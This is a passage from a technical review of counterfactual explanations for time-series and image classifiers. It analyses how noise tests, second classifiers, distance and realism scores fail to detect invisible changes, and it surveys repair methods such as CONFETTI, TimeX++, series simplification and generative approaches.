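Two recent studies with more participants used tables. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026), 167 people each rated 12 counterfactuals on questions such as whether the explanation was satisfying. Each table highlighted the changed features and came with a short description. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) uses ratings that 206 people gave 30 counterfactuals on eight scales, including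 trust, completeness and understandability. Neither set of ratings measures whether people's beliefs about the classifier were true.

High ratings don't show that an explanation has helped people understand a system. Delaney and colleagues describe an experiment by van der Waa and colleagues with a simulated app that advised people with diabetes on insulin. Counterfactual explanations did not improve participants' ability to predict the right answers, and people followed the app's advice even when it was wrong. Delaney and colleagues warn that explanations may make people more satisfied with a system without giving them any insight into how it works.

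Searches of recent preprints found no study that compared readers given sensitive counterfactuals with readers given counterfactuals that pass the removal test. In one respect the comparison is unnecessary, because a sensitive counterfactual for one classifier can produce the same picture as a passing one for another. People who see only the picture would draw the same conclusion about both classifiers, but it would be true of only one.

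Researchers still need to measure how many readers draw these conclusions and how confident they are. They could show people a plot, then a new recording with the same visible changes, and ask which class the classifier will assign to it. They would also have to observe how readers act on their beliefs, because in pilot studies by Sixt and colleagues, participants considered a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased.

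## What noise tests, second classifiers and image scores detect

Few studies check directly whether a counterfactual depends on invisible changes, but many run other tests that might reveal it. Some add noise to the counterfactual or to the original, and some run the counterfactual through another classifier. Researchers working with images have also developed several scores for how small or realistic the changes are.

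The linear classifier from the earlier worked example makes these tests easier to compare. It gives the original a score of −1.00 and the counterfactual +0.07, but without the 148 invisible changes of 0.005, the counterfactual would score −0.30. A test that detects dependence on invisible changes should flag this counterfactual.

### Adding noise to the counterfactual

A noise test checks whether a counterfactual keeps its class when every value is slightly off, as when an instrument is imprecise or a person follows advice only roughly. The main results for time series come from *Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Should be Human-Centered and Temporally Coherent*. It covers Native Guide, CoMTE, TSEvo and AB-CF, which replaces the segments that most influence the prediction. Three of the four datasets (ECG200, ECG5000 and TwoLeadECG) contain single-channel heartbeats, and the fourth,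 Epilepsy, has three channels.

Chukwu and colleagues drew 100 test series for each method and dataset, generated one counterfactual for each series, and kept the valid ones. On ECG200, this left 60 for AB-CF, 72 for Native Guide and 90 each for CoMTE and TSEvo. They then added random noise to every value of the counterfactuals and the originals, raised the noise level from 0 to 1.2, and recorded how many series kept their predicted class. The noise level is the standard deviation of the noise divided by that of the series.

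They conclude that counterfactuals are highly sensitive to noise, and their validity curves for ECG200 seem to support this. At a noise level of 0.4, fewer than 40% of the counterfactuals from TSEvo and Native Guide kept their class, while more than 65% of the corresponding original series kept theirs even at 1.2. AB-CF's counterfactuals also lost validity quickly, and CoMTE's more gradually.

The classifier's confidence changed much less. In the ECG200 table, the average confidence for counterfactuals changes by at most 0.05 at a noise level of 0.2, but the columns for counterfactuals and originals appear to be swapped. According to the text, noise hardly affected the originals and increased the confidence for some of TSEvo's counterfactuals. That description of the counterfactuals fits the column labelled as originals. If the columns are swapped, the average for counterfactuals changed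 by up to 0.13.

The predicted class can change without affecting either number, because confidence here means the probability of whichever class the classifier predicts. For example, if a counterfactual has a probability of 0.55 for the intended class before the noise and 0.55 for the original class afterwards, its confidence hasn't changed. The validity curves are therefore better evidence than the averages.

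In the validity curves, fewer than 40% of the counterfactuals kept their class under noise, and a thin margin can't explain a figure that low. With a linear classifier, noise raises the score as often as it lowers it, so even a counterfactual just past the boundary would keep its class about half the time. Perhaps the network tends to put noisy series into one particular class. Of TSEvo's 90 counterfactuals, 62 had class 0 as their target and 28 had class 1. If noise sent every series to class 1, 69% of the originals would keep their class but only 31% of the counterfactuals would. The same calculation for Native Guide gives 64% and 36%. These numbers are close to the reported ones, so part of the gap between originals and counterfactuals may come from the mix of classes rather than from fragile counterfactuals. Separate validity curves for the two directions would show how much.

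The confidence table also helps with a question that Kan and colleagues left open, which is how far each method's counterfactuals lie from the decision boundary. The classifier was less confident about TSEvo's counterfactuals than about the originals, by an average of 0.37 when the target was class 1 and 0.45 when it was class 0. Since confidence can't exceed 1, the averages for TSEvo were at most 0.63 and 0.55, close to the boundary of 0.5. CoMTE, which had to copy a whole training series because ECG200 has only one channel, had averages within 0.05 of the originals'. Native Guide was in between, at 0.22 and 0.29 below the originals. This fits the conjecture that methods that copy real data stay farther from the boundary, although the classifier was not one of those in the benchmark.

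### Where noise and removal disagree

Noise can flip the classification of a counterfactual that has no invisible changes, and it can fail to flip one that depends on them. The table shows both cases for the linear classifier. Its 148 ordinary weights have size 0.5 and the other two have size 0.7, so noise with a standard deviation of s at each point typically changes the score by 6.2 × s.

| Counterfactual | Score | Without invisible changes | Sens | Flips with noise of 0.005 | Flips with noise of 0.2 |
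|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | +0.07 | −0.30 | 1 | 1% | 48% |
| Two visible changes only | +0.02 | +0.02 | 0 | 26% | 49% |

The second counterfactual passes the removal test because it has no invisible changes to remove. Adding noise still often changes its predicted class because it lies so close to the decision boundary.

In the worked example, by contrast, the counterfactual survives noise of 0.005 in 99% of trials, even though that noise is as large as the invisible changes. Random noise mostly cancels out, whereas the invisible changes all push the score in the same direction.

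Stronger noise doesn't solve this. At 0.2, about half of the trials flip in both rows, so the result can't distinguish a counterfactual that depends on invisible changes from one that is merely close to the boundary. Noise of this size is also easy to see, since in a series with a range of 4 it is 20 times the threshold and visibly moves about 96% of the points.

### Changing the original

Other tests make small changes to the original input and search for a new counterfactual, to check whether similar inputs get similar explanations. Artelt, Vaquet and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations*, treat this as a matter of fairness. They imagine two applicants in similar financial situations who are both refused a loan. One is told that a slightly higher income would be enough, and the other that she needs a much higher income and several other improvements.

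They define instability as the average distance between the counterfactual for the original and the counterfactual for a randomly altered copy of it. For a linear classifier, they calculate it exactly. Let w be the weights, scaled so that their squares add up to 1, and leave out the constant term. The closest counterfactual to x by straight-line distance is then

x̂ = x − (w·x)w

If noise δ shifts the original, the closest counterfactual shifts by δ − (w·δ)w, which is the part of the noise that runs parallel to the boundary. When the noise at each of d points has a variance of 1, the average squared length of this shift is

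d − 1

For a GunPoint series, which has 150 points, the instability is 149. Artelt and colleagues conclude that closest counterfactuals become less stable as the number of dimensions grows.

This instability overstates how much the explanation changes. Nearly all of it is noise, with an average squared length of 150, that carries over from the new original to the new counterfactual. The explanation is the difference between the original and the counterfactual, which is always a multiple of w. Its shape therefore stays the same, and its average squared shift is only 1.

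The result is also d − 1 for every linear classifier, regardless of its weights or the original's distance from the boundary, so we can't use it to tell whether invisible changes decide the class.

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) showed in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* that a small change to the original input can lead a search to a very different counterfactual, although they trained their classifiers to behave this way.

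### Setbacks

Virgolin and Fracaros (2022), in *On the Robustness of Sparse Counterfactual Explanations to Adverse Perturbations*, study a test that comes much closer to removing invisible changes. They consider someone who tries to follow a counterfactual but has bad luck, such as a patient whose blood pressure falls less than planned. They call it a setback when a feature that should change ends up part of the way back towards its original value.

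Any setback provably makes an optimal counterfactual invalid, and undoing the invisible changes is one such setback. The proof uses the same argument that showed earlier why a perfect search produces sensitive counterfactuals.

Their test can be adapted to detect invisible changes. Suppose every changed point in the worked example moves back toward its original value by 0.01, or all the way if its change was smaller. The invisible changes disappear, the two visible ones shrink from 0.5 to 0.49, and the score falls to −0.314, so the test flags the counterfactual. The test can also raise a false alarm, because it shrinks the visible changes too. If a counterfactual had only the two visible changes, its score could drop from +0.01 to −0.004.

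Virgolin and Fracaros use a separate test for features that should stay the same, in which they vary these features at random and calculate how often the counterfactual keeps its class. They consider disturbances to these features more serious, because the person may have no way to reverse them. If a bank refuses certain loans when inflation is high, an applicant can't get around this by saving more.

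The test varies the features that a search left unchanged, so it has nothing to vary when the search alters all 150 values of a series. A threshold would let the test count the 148 points with invisible changes as unchanged, but random variation at those points would mostly cancel out, as it does in the noise test.

### Distance and realism scores for images

Researchers who work with images usually rely on scores for the size and realism of the changes. Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent (2021), in *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals*, audited the scores that at least two earlier publications had used, because they knew of little or no research on what these scores actually measure. The main ones are:

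- **Distance**: the sum of the absolute pixel changes plus the straight-line distance. Lower is better.
- **IM1**: a ratio of two reconstruction errors. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it. One autoencoder learns from images of the target class and another from images of the original class. IM1 divides the first one's error on the counterfactual by the second one's, so a low value means that the image resembles the target class more.
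- **IM2**: the difference between the reconstructions by the target-class autoencoder and one trained on all classes, divided by the sum of the pixel values. Low values are supposed to indicate that people can interpret the image.
- **FID** (Fréchet Inception Distance): a comparison of two whole sets of images. A network turns each image into a list of numbers, and the score measures how far the averages and covariances of these numbers differ between the sets. Lower is better.

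They applied the scores to three methods. The first was the gradient form of Wachter's search. The second, by Van Looveren and Klaise, also follows gradients but steers towards typical examples of the target class. The third was their own generative method, which edits the image inside a network that can both classify and generate. On CelebA-HQ, a collection of face photographs, the counterfactuals had to add or remove makeup.

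| Score on CelebA-HQ | Wachter's search | Prototype-guided search | Generative method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance (lower is better) | 147.0 | 344.0 | 684.3 |
| IM1 (lower is better) | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.03 |
| IM2 × 100 (lower is better) | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| FID (lower is better) | 205.6 | 484.1 | 98.4 |
| Agreement of a second classifier | 82.8% | 32.8% | 89.9% |

The researchers judged that the generative method made the most convincing changes, while the other methods made tiny changes that resembled adversarial attacks. The distance score ranked the methods in the opposite order. The researchers also found two counterfactuals meant to turn the same handwritten 7 into a 9. The one that still looked like a 7 had a distance score about ten times better than the one that looked like a 9.

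IM1 and IM2 hardly distinguished the methods on the faces. One reason may be that an autoencoder trained only on faces without makeup reconstructs a face with makeup almost as well as one trained on faces with makeup, so the ratio of their errors is always close to 1. On the digits, IM2 gave a nearly black image a better score than a readable 8, because a black image contains little to reconstruct and the two autoencoders that IM2 compares produce similar outputs.

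The generative method had the best FID (lower is better) on the faces but not on the digits, where it scored 90.7 and Wachter's search scored 50.2. Hvilshøj and colleagues suggest that the network that computes the score may filter out tiny changes, or that such changes don't affect the averages.

An unaltered copy of the original image would get a perfect distance score of 0. If every counterfactual were an unaltered copy, the two sets of images would be identical, so FID would also be 0 and only validity would fail. A search that adds just enough invisible change to flip the class would pass on validity while keeping nearly perfect scores on distance, and possibly on FID. Reporting more of these scores together doesn't help, since the same counterfactual does well on all of them.

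Undoing the invisible changes would also barely affect distance. It would affect the realism scores only if the network used to compute them is sensitive to changes that people can't see.

### The oracle score and the Label Variation Score

Hvilshøj and colleagues propose two more scores that use separately trained classifiers. They assume that tiny adversarial changes depend on the quirks of one network, so the changes should not affect another network's output.

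The oracle score is the share of valid counterfactuals to which the explained classifier f and a second classifier o assign the same class:

Oracle = 1/|C| · Σ 𝟙(f(c) = o(c))

The sum runs over all counterfactuals c in the set C. The Label Variation Score (LVS) is for data with several labels per image, such as makeup, lipstick and smiling. A separate classifier for each label predicts probabilities for the original image and for its counterfactual. The LVS is the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two predictions, which measures how much they differ. When a counterfactual adds makeup, the LVS should be high for makeup and low for smiling. A high score for lipstick is also acceptable, because lipstick is part of makeup.

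The researchers tested the LVS on FakeMNIST, an artificial dataset whose labels depend only on ten pixels in the top left corner, not on the digit shown. The generative method had a high LVS for the label and zero for the digit, so it changed the right pixels and left the digit alone. The other two methods changed the digits as well. This is useful evidence because the researchers knew which pixels mattered. On the faces, the LVS also favoured the generative method, which affected makeup, lipstick and attractiveness more than the unrelated labels.

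The LVS could show that the visible changes in a picture don't affect the intended label. But it needs several labels for each example, and a GunPoint recording has only one. It also can't detect changes to anything without a label.

The oracle score needs no extra labels, but its results are less clear. On the faces, the second network assigned the target class to 82.8% of the images from Wachter's search, despite their tiny changes, and to 89.9% of those from the generative method. The 7-point difference is larger than the statistical uncertainty, which is between 1 and 2 points for each method, but it is small for two methods whose pictures looked so different.

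The comparison isn't quite fair either. Wachter's search explained a convolutional network, and the second classifier had the same design but different random starting weights. The generative method explained its own, different network. If similar networks share weaknesses, this setup favoured Wachter's search.

The second classifier's own mistakes can also raise the score. Suppose it misclassifies 10% of the original faces. With only two classes, it already assigns those faces to the target class, so they would count toward the score even if nothing were changed. A study should therefore report how often the second classifier assigns the unaltered originals to the target class.

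On the handwritten digits, the score for Wachter's search fell from 73.4% to 48.3% when the researchers stored pixel values between 0 and 1 instead of between −0.5 and 0.5. The counterfactuals were the same, but the researchers had to train new networks for the new range. The scores for the other two methods changed by little more than a point. Tiny changes may produce images that networks classify differently, which would make the score depend heavily on which network judges them.

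The methods ranked in the same order in both cases, and again when the researchers repeated the evaluation using ten networks with different starting weights. The oracle score can therefore show that one method is better than another on the same data with the same judge, but a score of 73% has little meaning on its own.

### When invisible changes transfer

The oracle score works only if invisible changes don't also change the second classifier's prediction. Hvilshøj and colleagues acknowledge that an attack on one classifier may also work on another, which would produce an undeserved good score.

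Testing a counterfactual on a second classifier works only if the two classifiers respond differently to small changes. In the linear example, suppose the second classifier also gives the original −1.00 and has the same weights of 0.7 at the two visible points. At the other 148 points, its weights are the same size as the first classifier's but may have the opposite sign. If half of the signs match, the invisible changes cancel out, the counterfactual scores −0.30, and the second classifier rejects it. If at least 135 of the 148 signs match, the invisible changes add more than 0.30, and the second classifier accepts it.

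Two classifiers trained on the same data may well have learned the same thing. The experiment by Ilyas and colleagues suggested that some tiny alterations contain patterns that help to predict the label. A second network can learn these patterns as easily as the first. It would then confirm the counterfactual, which would still mislead a person looking at the plot.

The second classifier can also accept a counterfactual for a different reason. If its weights at the two visible points are 1.1 instead of 0.7, the visible changes add 1.10, which is enough for it but not for the classifier being explained. Agreement between the two would then not reveal that the classifier being explained needed the invisible changes.

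Rejection by a second classifier doesn't prove that a counterfactual depends on changes too small to see. The changes may be large and obvious but alter only the first classifier's prediction, because it relies on a feature that the second doesn't use. The plot would then accurately explain an unusual classifier, and the counterfactual would pass the removal test.

### Committees of classifiers

Using several different classifiers makes the result less dependent on one network. *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Väth, Frühwald and colleagues, 2023) did this for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Its counterfactuals come from a diffusion model, which adds noise to an image and then removes it while the classifier's gradients steer the result towards the target class. The method also used guidance from a robust classifier, whose gradients tend to produce changes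 that people recognise.

The study used six trained classifiers of different designs and an untrained one as a control. It explained each classifier in turn and used all except SimCLR to evaluate the results for the others. The main comparison covered 300 images per classifier, with related pairs of classes such as cheetah and leopard.

Väth and colleagues replaced the oracle score with *oracle target accuracy*, the share of counterfactuals that a second classifier assigns to the target class. The oracle score counts any agreement between the two classifiers, so it would rise even if both classified an intended leopard as a tiger.

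| Explained classifier | Images that reached the target class | Images that convinced each trained judge |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 99% | 32–43% |
| UNet | 99% | 36–57% |
| ConvNeXt | 95% | 28–54% |
| Swin | 90% | 30–64% |
| Robust ResNet-50 | 84% | 66–76% |
| SimCLR | 45% | 7–20% |
| Untrained network | 0% | 14–23% |

Most counterfactuals changed the prediction of the classifier they were meant for, but the other classifiers usually did not assign them to the target class. This gap was far wider without guidance from the robust classifier. AlexNet still assigned 98% of its counterfactuals to the target class, but the trained judge classifiers did so for only 3% to 10%.

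A 100% acceptance rate is not a realistic goal, because the judges make mistakes. The robust ResNet-50 classifies only 57.9% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly, and would reject many photographs of real leopards. The judges are also not fully independent. ConvNeXt and Swin, the two most accurate networks, accepted each other's counterfactuals more often than most of the other judges did. Using many similar networks may therefore add little to using one.

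None of the untrained network's counterfactuals reached the target class, because its predictions are random, yet the trained judges assigned 14% to 23% of them to that class. Guidance from the robust classifier had changed the images in a recognisable direction. These images explain nothing about the untrained network, so a study should count only valid counterfactuals when it reports how many the judges assigned to the target class.

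Low acceptance doesn't necessarily mean the method is bad. Väth and colleagues argue that the method may be correctly revealing that a classifier relies on features with little connection to the class, and that users should trust such a classifier less. This defence is fair if people can see the changes. If they can't, they learn from the low number that something is wrong, but not what the classifier reacted to.

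### Testing on a distilled copy

In *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) replace the independent second classifier with a new network that they train, from different random weights, to imitate the explained network's outputs. Their *non-adversarial rate* is the share of successful counterfactuals that also change the new network's prediction.

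A copy trained on the explained classifier's outputs provides a better test of that classifier than an independent classifier does. The copy should respond to the same large features, so if it rejects a counterfactual, that is stronger evidence that the counterfactual relies on a quirk of the original weights. But a copy that matches the original too closely may also respond to the same tiny changes, and the test would then fail to detect them.

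The researchers compared four methods on faces, artificial squares and images of tissue. On the plain task of changing a smile, the rates ranged from 78% to 98%. When they added a small copyright tag that tended to appear with one of the two classes, two methods, DiME and FastDiME, fell to 12% and 15%, while the researchers' own method, SCE, reached 100%. But SCE has an advantage in a test that uses a distilled network, because it uses another distilled network to search for counterfactuals.

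The rate also needs to appear next to the share of attempts that succeeded. On the squares, the ACE method had a rate of 100%, but only 3.4% of its attempts had changed the prediction.

Bender and colleagues propose four more measures:

- The *dominant rate* compares how often a counterfactual changes the classifier's main feature with how often that feature really dominates.
- Their *sparsity* measures whether a counterfactual concentrates its effect on one attribute, such as hair colour. If one attribute changes by 1 and the other 39 by 0.1 each, sparsity is 0.9.
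- *Diversity* measures how much two counterfactuals for the same image differ.
- *Gain* is the share of a classifier's errors that disappear after retraining with the help of the counterfactuals.

Gain is appealing because it measures whether explanations are useful. But the user who interprets the counterfactuals is a program that knows all the correct labels and isn't limited by human vision, so a classifier could improve because of changes no person would notice. Bender and colleagues themselves observe that some counterfactuals from ACE are hard to tell from the originals and could mislead people about the model. None of the five measures directly tests whether people can see the changes.

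### Questions and blind spots

| Test | Question it answers | Blind spot for invisible changes |
|---|---|---|
| Noise on the counterfactual | Does the class survive random errors? | Mild noise cancels out; strong noise flips anything near the boundary |
| Instability (Artelt and colleagues) | Do similar originals get similar counterfactuals? | Can be the same whether or not invisible changes decide the class |
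| Setbacks (Virgolin and Fracaros) | Does the class survive if changes fall short? | Catches them if the setback is about as large as the threshold, but can also reject thin margins |
| Distance | How much did the image change? | Rewards tiny changes |
| IM1 and IM2 | Can autoencoders rebuild the image as the target class? | Barely distinguish methods on complex images |
| FID | Does the whole set resemble real images? | Gives unaltered copies a perfect score |
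| Label Variation Score | Which labelled attributes changed? | Needs several labels; tiny changes may affect its classifiers too |
| Oracle score and committees | Do other classifiers agree? | Misses changes that transfer, or visible changes that are enough only for the judge |
| Non-adversarial rate | Does a distilled copy change its prediction too? | The copy may have learned the same dependence on tiny changes |

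## Making the visible changes carry the prediction

The removal test produces a version of each counterfactual that keeps only the visible changes. If the classifier assigns that version to the intended class, a developer can publish it in place of the original. The plot will look the same, but it will now show every change. If the classifier doesn't assign it to the intended class, the developer needs a new search that reaches that class through visible changes alone.

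### A repair procedure

The following procedure is inferred from the removal test. None of the studies discussed so far evaluates it, so its success rate is unknown.

1. Undo every change below the threshold and classify the result.
2. If the result belongs to the intended class, use it as the counterfactual and stop.
3. Otherwise, fix the points with invisible changes at their original values and search again over the remaining points.
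4. Go back to step 1, because the new search may leave invisible changes at some of the remaining points.
5. If a search with fixed points finds nothing valid, release them, demand a wider margin, and start again.

Steps 1 to 4 can't go on forever. A counterfactual that fails must have at least one invisible change, so at least one more point is fixed after each failure. Step 5 might never end, so it needs a limit on the number of attempts.

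In the earlier worked example, two visible changes of 0.5 and 148 invisible ones of 0.005 raised the score from −1.00 to +0.07. If the 148 points are fixed, each of the other two must change by more than 0.714 to bring the score above zero. Another option is to leave all the points free and require a score of 0.74, the most that changes below the threshold could contribute at those 148 points.

| Counterfactual | Two visible changes | Score | Visible-only score | Sum of changes | Straight-line distance |
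|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 0.50 each | +0.07 | −0.30 | 1.74 | 0.71 |
| 148 points fixed | 0.75 each | +0.05 | +0.05 | 1.50 | 1.06 |
| Wider margin | 0.98 each | +0.74 | +0.37 | 2.70 | 1.39 |

Fixing the points raises the straight-line distance by half. The sum of changes falls because the two visible points have larger weights, so the same amount of change raises the score more. This is possible only if the first search failed to find the smallest possible sum.

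The wider margin requires a larger change in this example, but it doesn't need a list of fixed points. For a neural network, the developer wouldn't know the necessary margin in advance and would have to raise it in stages, repeating the removal test each time.

A developer could also build the threshold into the search by resetting all changes below it to the original values before every classification. The classifier would then score only versions whose changes are all visible. This would suit TSEvo or the Nelder–Mead procedure, which need only scores. A gradient search would get stuck because a small first step at any point would be reset and would not change the score.

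### Restricting which points may change

Methods that copy a stretch of a real recording, such as Native Guide, leave every point outside that stretch unchanged. How much this helps depends on the length of the stretch. *Shapelet-based Model-agnostic Counterfactual Local Explanations for Time Series Classification* (2024) presents Time-CF, which replaces one short segment. In the paper's experiments, Native Guide and a search from the mlxtend library had to modify nearly all time steps.

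Limiting the number of changed points usually makes the changes larger. In *Motif-guided Time Series Counterfactual Explanations* (2022), the search from the Alibi library produced the counterfactuals closest to the original series but changed the most points. Someone who chose a method by distance alone would pick the one most likely to scatter small changes over the series.

*Multi-SpaCE* points out that copying a whole stretch often makes changes that aren't needed for the new prediction. Multi-objective searches try to remove these changes. They look for counterfactuals that no other candidate beats on every objective, such as sparsity and plausibility, and the user then chooses among them.

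### CONFETTI

CONFETTI, the method that Paredes Cetina and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, combines copying with such a search. It has four steps:

1. It finds the nearest unlike neighbour, considering only examples to which the classifier gives a probability of at least θ for their predicted class.
2. It uses the network's class activation map, which scores how strongly each time step supports a class, to find the most influential window of the neighbour.
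3. It copies the neighbour's values for that window into every channel of the original. The window starts at two steps and grows until the intended class has a probability of at least θ.
4. A genetic algorithm decides, for each value in the window, whether to keep the original or use the neighbour's. It tries to raise the classifier's confidence while reducing the number of changed values and the distance, and it repeats this with shorter windows until it finds no more solutions.

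The method returns all the solutions it found and recommends one. A weight α between 0 and 1 sets the relative importance of confidence and sparsity in this choice.

Paredes Cetina and colleagues compared CONFETTI with CoMTE, SETS and TSEvo on two convolutional models, a fully convolutional network and a ResNet. All of CONFETTI's counterfactuals were valid, compared with 91–93% of CoMTE's and a smaller share of the other two methods'. On the fully convolutional network, the sum of CONFETTI's changes averaged between 100 and 146, depending on the settings, compared with 284 for CoMTE and 955 for TSEvo.

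None of their measures tests the effect of tiny changes. CONFETTI's design should reduce the problem but doesn't rule it out. A single mutation can restore an original value exactly, so the search can easily discard harmless tiny changes. But if the neighbour is within 0.25% of the original at some point, and copying that value keeps the probability just above θ, the search is likely to keep the change.

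The results also give a measured price for a wider margin. With α at 0.5, Paredes Cetina and colleagues raised θ from 0.51 to 0.95:

| | Convolutional, θ = 0.51 | Convolutional, θ = 0.95 | ResNet, θ = 0.51 | ResNet, θ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.69 | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| Share of values changed | 15% | 19% | 15% | 18% |
| Sum of changes | 111.8 | 146.2 | 106.1 | 121.8 |
| Straight-line distance | 16.8 | 19.8 | 15.6 | 16.5 |

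Confidence here is 1 minus the probability of the original class. The sum of changes grew by 31% for one network and 15% for the other, which seems modest for such a large gain in confidence. Part of the increase may come from the choice of neighbour, since θ applies to that too. The results don't include how many counterfactuals would have failed the removal test at each setting.

A later comparison suggests that CONFETTI's margins are thin at low settings. In *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran CONFETTI on a Transformer, a different kind of network. On two-class heartbeat data, 97.7% of the counterfactuals were valid, and the average probability of the intended class, including the failures, was 0.505, so the valid ones must have averaged between 0.505 and 0.517. The worked example's counterfactual had a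 probability of 0.517 and failed the removal test.

On other data, validity fell as low as 62%, although Paredes Cetina and colleagues describe it as guaranteed by design. The type of network may be part of the reason, because CONFETTI skips the second and third steps if a network doesn't provide an activation map.

Zheng and colleagues propose a method of their own, TimeX++, to prevent counterfactuals from relying on what they call adversarial noise. One network learns a mask M that is 1 at the points that matter for the prediction and 0 elsewhere. Another proposes changes E, and the counterfactual is

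x̂ = x + M ⊙ E

where ⊙ multiplies the two point by point. Outside the mask, the change is therefore exactly zero. On the heartbeats, TimeX++ changed 8% of the points, compared with 29% for CONFETTI, and the average probability of the intended class was 0.85. But only 85% of its counterfactuals were valid, and the average change per point was three times as large. On one artificial dataset, it changed more than twice as many points as CONFETTI.

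The mask limits where changes occur but not how small they can be. Inside the mask, a change of 0.1% of the range is as invisible as it would be outside, so TimeX++ also needs the removal test.

### Simplifying the series

Another approach is to remove fine detail from the series itself. Marti-Perez, Håvardstun and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Simplification Algorithms for Interpretability of Time Series Classification*, replace a series with a few straight segments by keeping some of the original points and moving all the others onto the lines between them. The result has as many time steps as before, so the same classifier can process it.

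They measure two things. Complexity is the average share of points that the algorithm keeps. Loyalty is the share of series that the classifier still assigns to the same class after simplification:

Loyalty = 1/|P| · Σ 𝟙(f(x) = f(A(x)))

Here P is a set of test series and A(x) is the simplified version of x. They also use a version of loyalty that corrects for agreement by chance, which matters when most series belong to one class.

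They compared four algorithms. Optimal Simplification (OS) minimises the squared distance from the original plus a fixed penalty for each segment. Ramer–Douglas–Peucker (RDP) draws a line from the first point to the last, keeps the point farthest from the line if the gap exceeds a tolerance, and repeats this on both sides of that point. Visvalingam–Whyatt repeatedly deletes the point that forms the smallest triangle with its neighbours, and Bottom-Up merges short segments into longer ones.

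For each of 28 datasets with series shorter than 200 steps, they trained a convolutional network and simplified 100 series at 100 levels of detail. On average, the algorithms had to keep the following shares of points:

| Loyalty | OS | RDP | Visvalingam–Whyatt | Bottom-Up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 12% | 12% | 14% | 19% |
| 90% | 17% | 19% | 19% | 30% |
| 95% | 22% | 26% | 25% | 39% |

The number of segments needed varies widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. For GunPointAgeSpan, a dataset related to GunPoint, five segments were enough for 95% loyalty on series of 150 steps. For FacesUCR, with 131 steps, OS needed 61 segments and RDP needed 93, which barely simplifies the series.

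Marti-Perez and colleagues simplified typical examples of each class, but the same method could work for counterfactuals. If a developer simplifies the counterfactual, classifies the simplified version and plots exactly that version, the classifier can't rely on fine detail that the reader would miss. Five segments have only six corners, so the caption can list their exact heights, as a table lists the exact values for a loan.

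The original needs to be simplified too. Otherwise, the simplified counterfactual would differ from it slightly at almost every step, wherever the algorithm had smoothed out noise. In a fair pair, the simplified original would keep its class, and the counterfactual would have corners at the same times but different heights. Strictly speaking, the explanation would then apply only to the simplified original, and the developer should tell the reader so.

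For such pairs, the removal test should restore whole corners rather than single steps. Suppose a corner rises by 0.5 and the next corner, 60 steps away, stays where it is. The change shrinks evenly along the segment, and at the last step before the fixed corner it is only 0.008, below the threshold of 0.01 in a series with a range of 4. Undoing the change at that step alone would put a kink in a line that the reader can clearly see.

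Simplification can't help when the classifier relies on fine detail, because removing the detail changes the predicted class. Even at 95% loyalty, one simplified series in twenty gets a different class from the original, so the developer should classify each simplified series before showing it.

### Generating images instead of editing pixels

For images, researchers mostly use generative models to make counterfactuals visible. In *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022) guide a diffusion model with the classifier's gradient, as Väth and colleagues later did. The 2022 method starts from a partly noised copy of the photograph and adds a distance term to keep the result close to the original. With an ordinary classifier, the changes were barely visible and the results closely resembled adversarial examples.

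One method solves this with a second, robust classifier. It follows the robust classifier's gradient as long as that gradient lies within 30° of the explained classifier's gradient. If the angle is larger, the method turns the robust gradient until it is exactly 30° away. Each step, if small enough, then still raises the explained classifier's score. The changes also become visible. For example, a mosque turns into a church by gaining a new roof and towers.

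However, the explained classifier may still respond mainly to faint noise from its own gradient, while the robust classifier supplies the towers. At an angle of 30°, each step combines 0.87 parts of the explained classifier's gradient direction (cos 30°) with 0.50 parts of a direction at right angles to it (sin 30°). The diffusion model may remove some of the noise. A developer could check by undoing the faint changes and seeing whether the explained classifier still labels the image a church with only the new towers.

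Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, avoid editing pixels altogether. An encoder E compresses the image into a short list of numbers z, and a generator G turns such a list back into an image. The search changes only the list:

z ← z + η ∇f(G(z))

Here f is the score that should rise and η is the step size. The search stops when the generated image reaches the target score, so there is no distance term to tune. In one example, a network misclassified a handwritten 6 as a 0. Over 1,000 steps, the search lengthened the stroke at the top left, and the probability of a 6 rose to 0.70.

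Searching over the generator's input z limits the results to images the generator can produce, which rules out most pixel noise. But a small change to z can still shift many pixels slightly. Goldwasser and Hooker give six examples for a classifier that judged faces by their smiles, and they describe three as much more subtle than the others.

A normalising flow is a reversible network that can calculate how probable an input is. Lenkiewicz, Musiałek and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Latent Space with Normalizing Flows*, use one to steer a search of this kind towards lists z that are typical of the intended class. Their method, PLACE, also penalises distance from the original and has a margin built in. Its classification term is

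max(0.5 + ε − p, 0)

where p is the probability of the intended class and ε is 0.05 in the experiments on faces. The search therefore gets no further reward for confidence above 0.55, a raw score of only 0.20.

They compared PLACE with two other methods that search in a compressed representation:

| Measure | PLACE | CLARITY | REVISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log density, digits (higher is better) | −120.7 | −134.1 | −135.7 |
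| Distance, digits | 16.0 | 13.9 | 13.8 |
| Log density, faces (higher is better) | −1,951 | −2,210 | −1,909 |
| Distance, faces | 92.7 | 79.0 | 265.4 |
| FID, faces (lower is better) | 124.3 | 105.0 | 442.7 |

On the digits, PLACE found the most typical counterfactuals, but their distance was about 15% greater. On the faces, REVISE had the best density but by far the worst realism score (FID), so a high density for z doesn't guarantee that the image looks real. Lenkiewicz and colleagues left a comparison with diffusion methods for later work.

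### Visible changes that the classifier does not need

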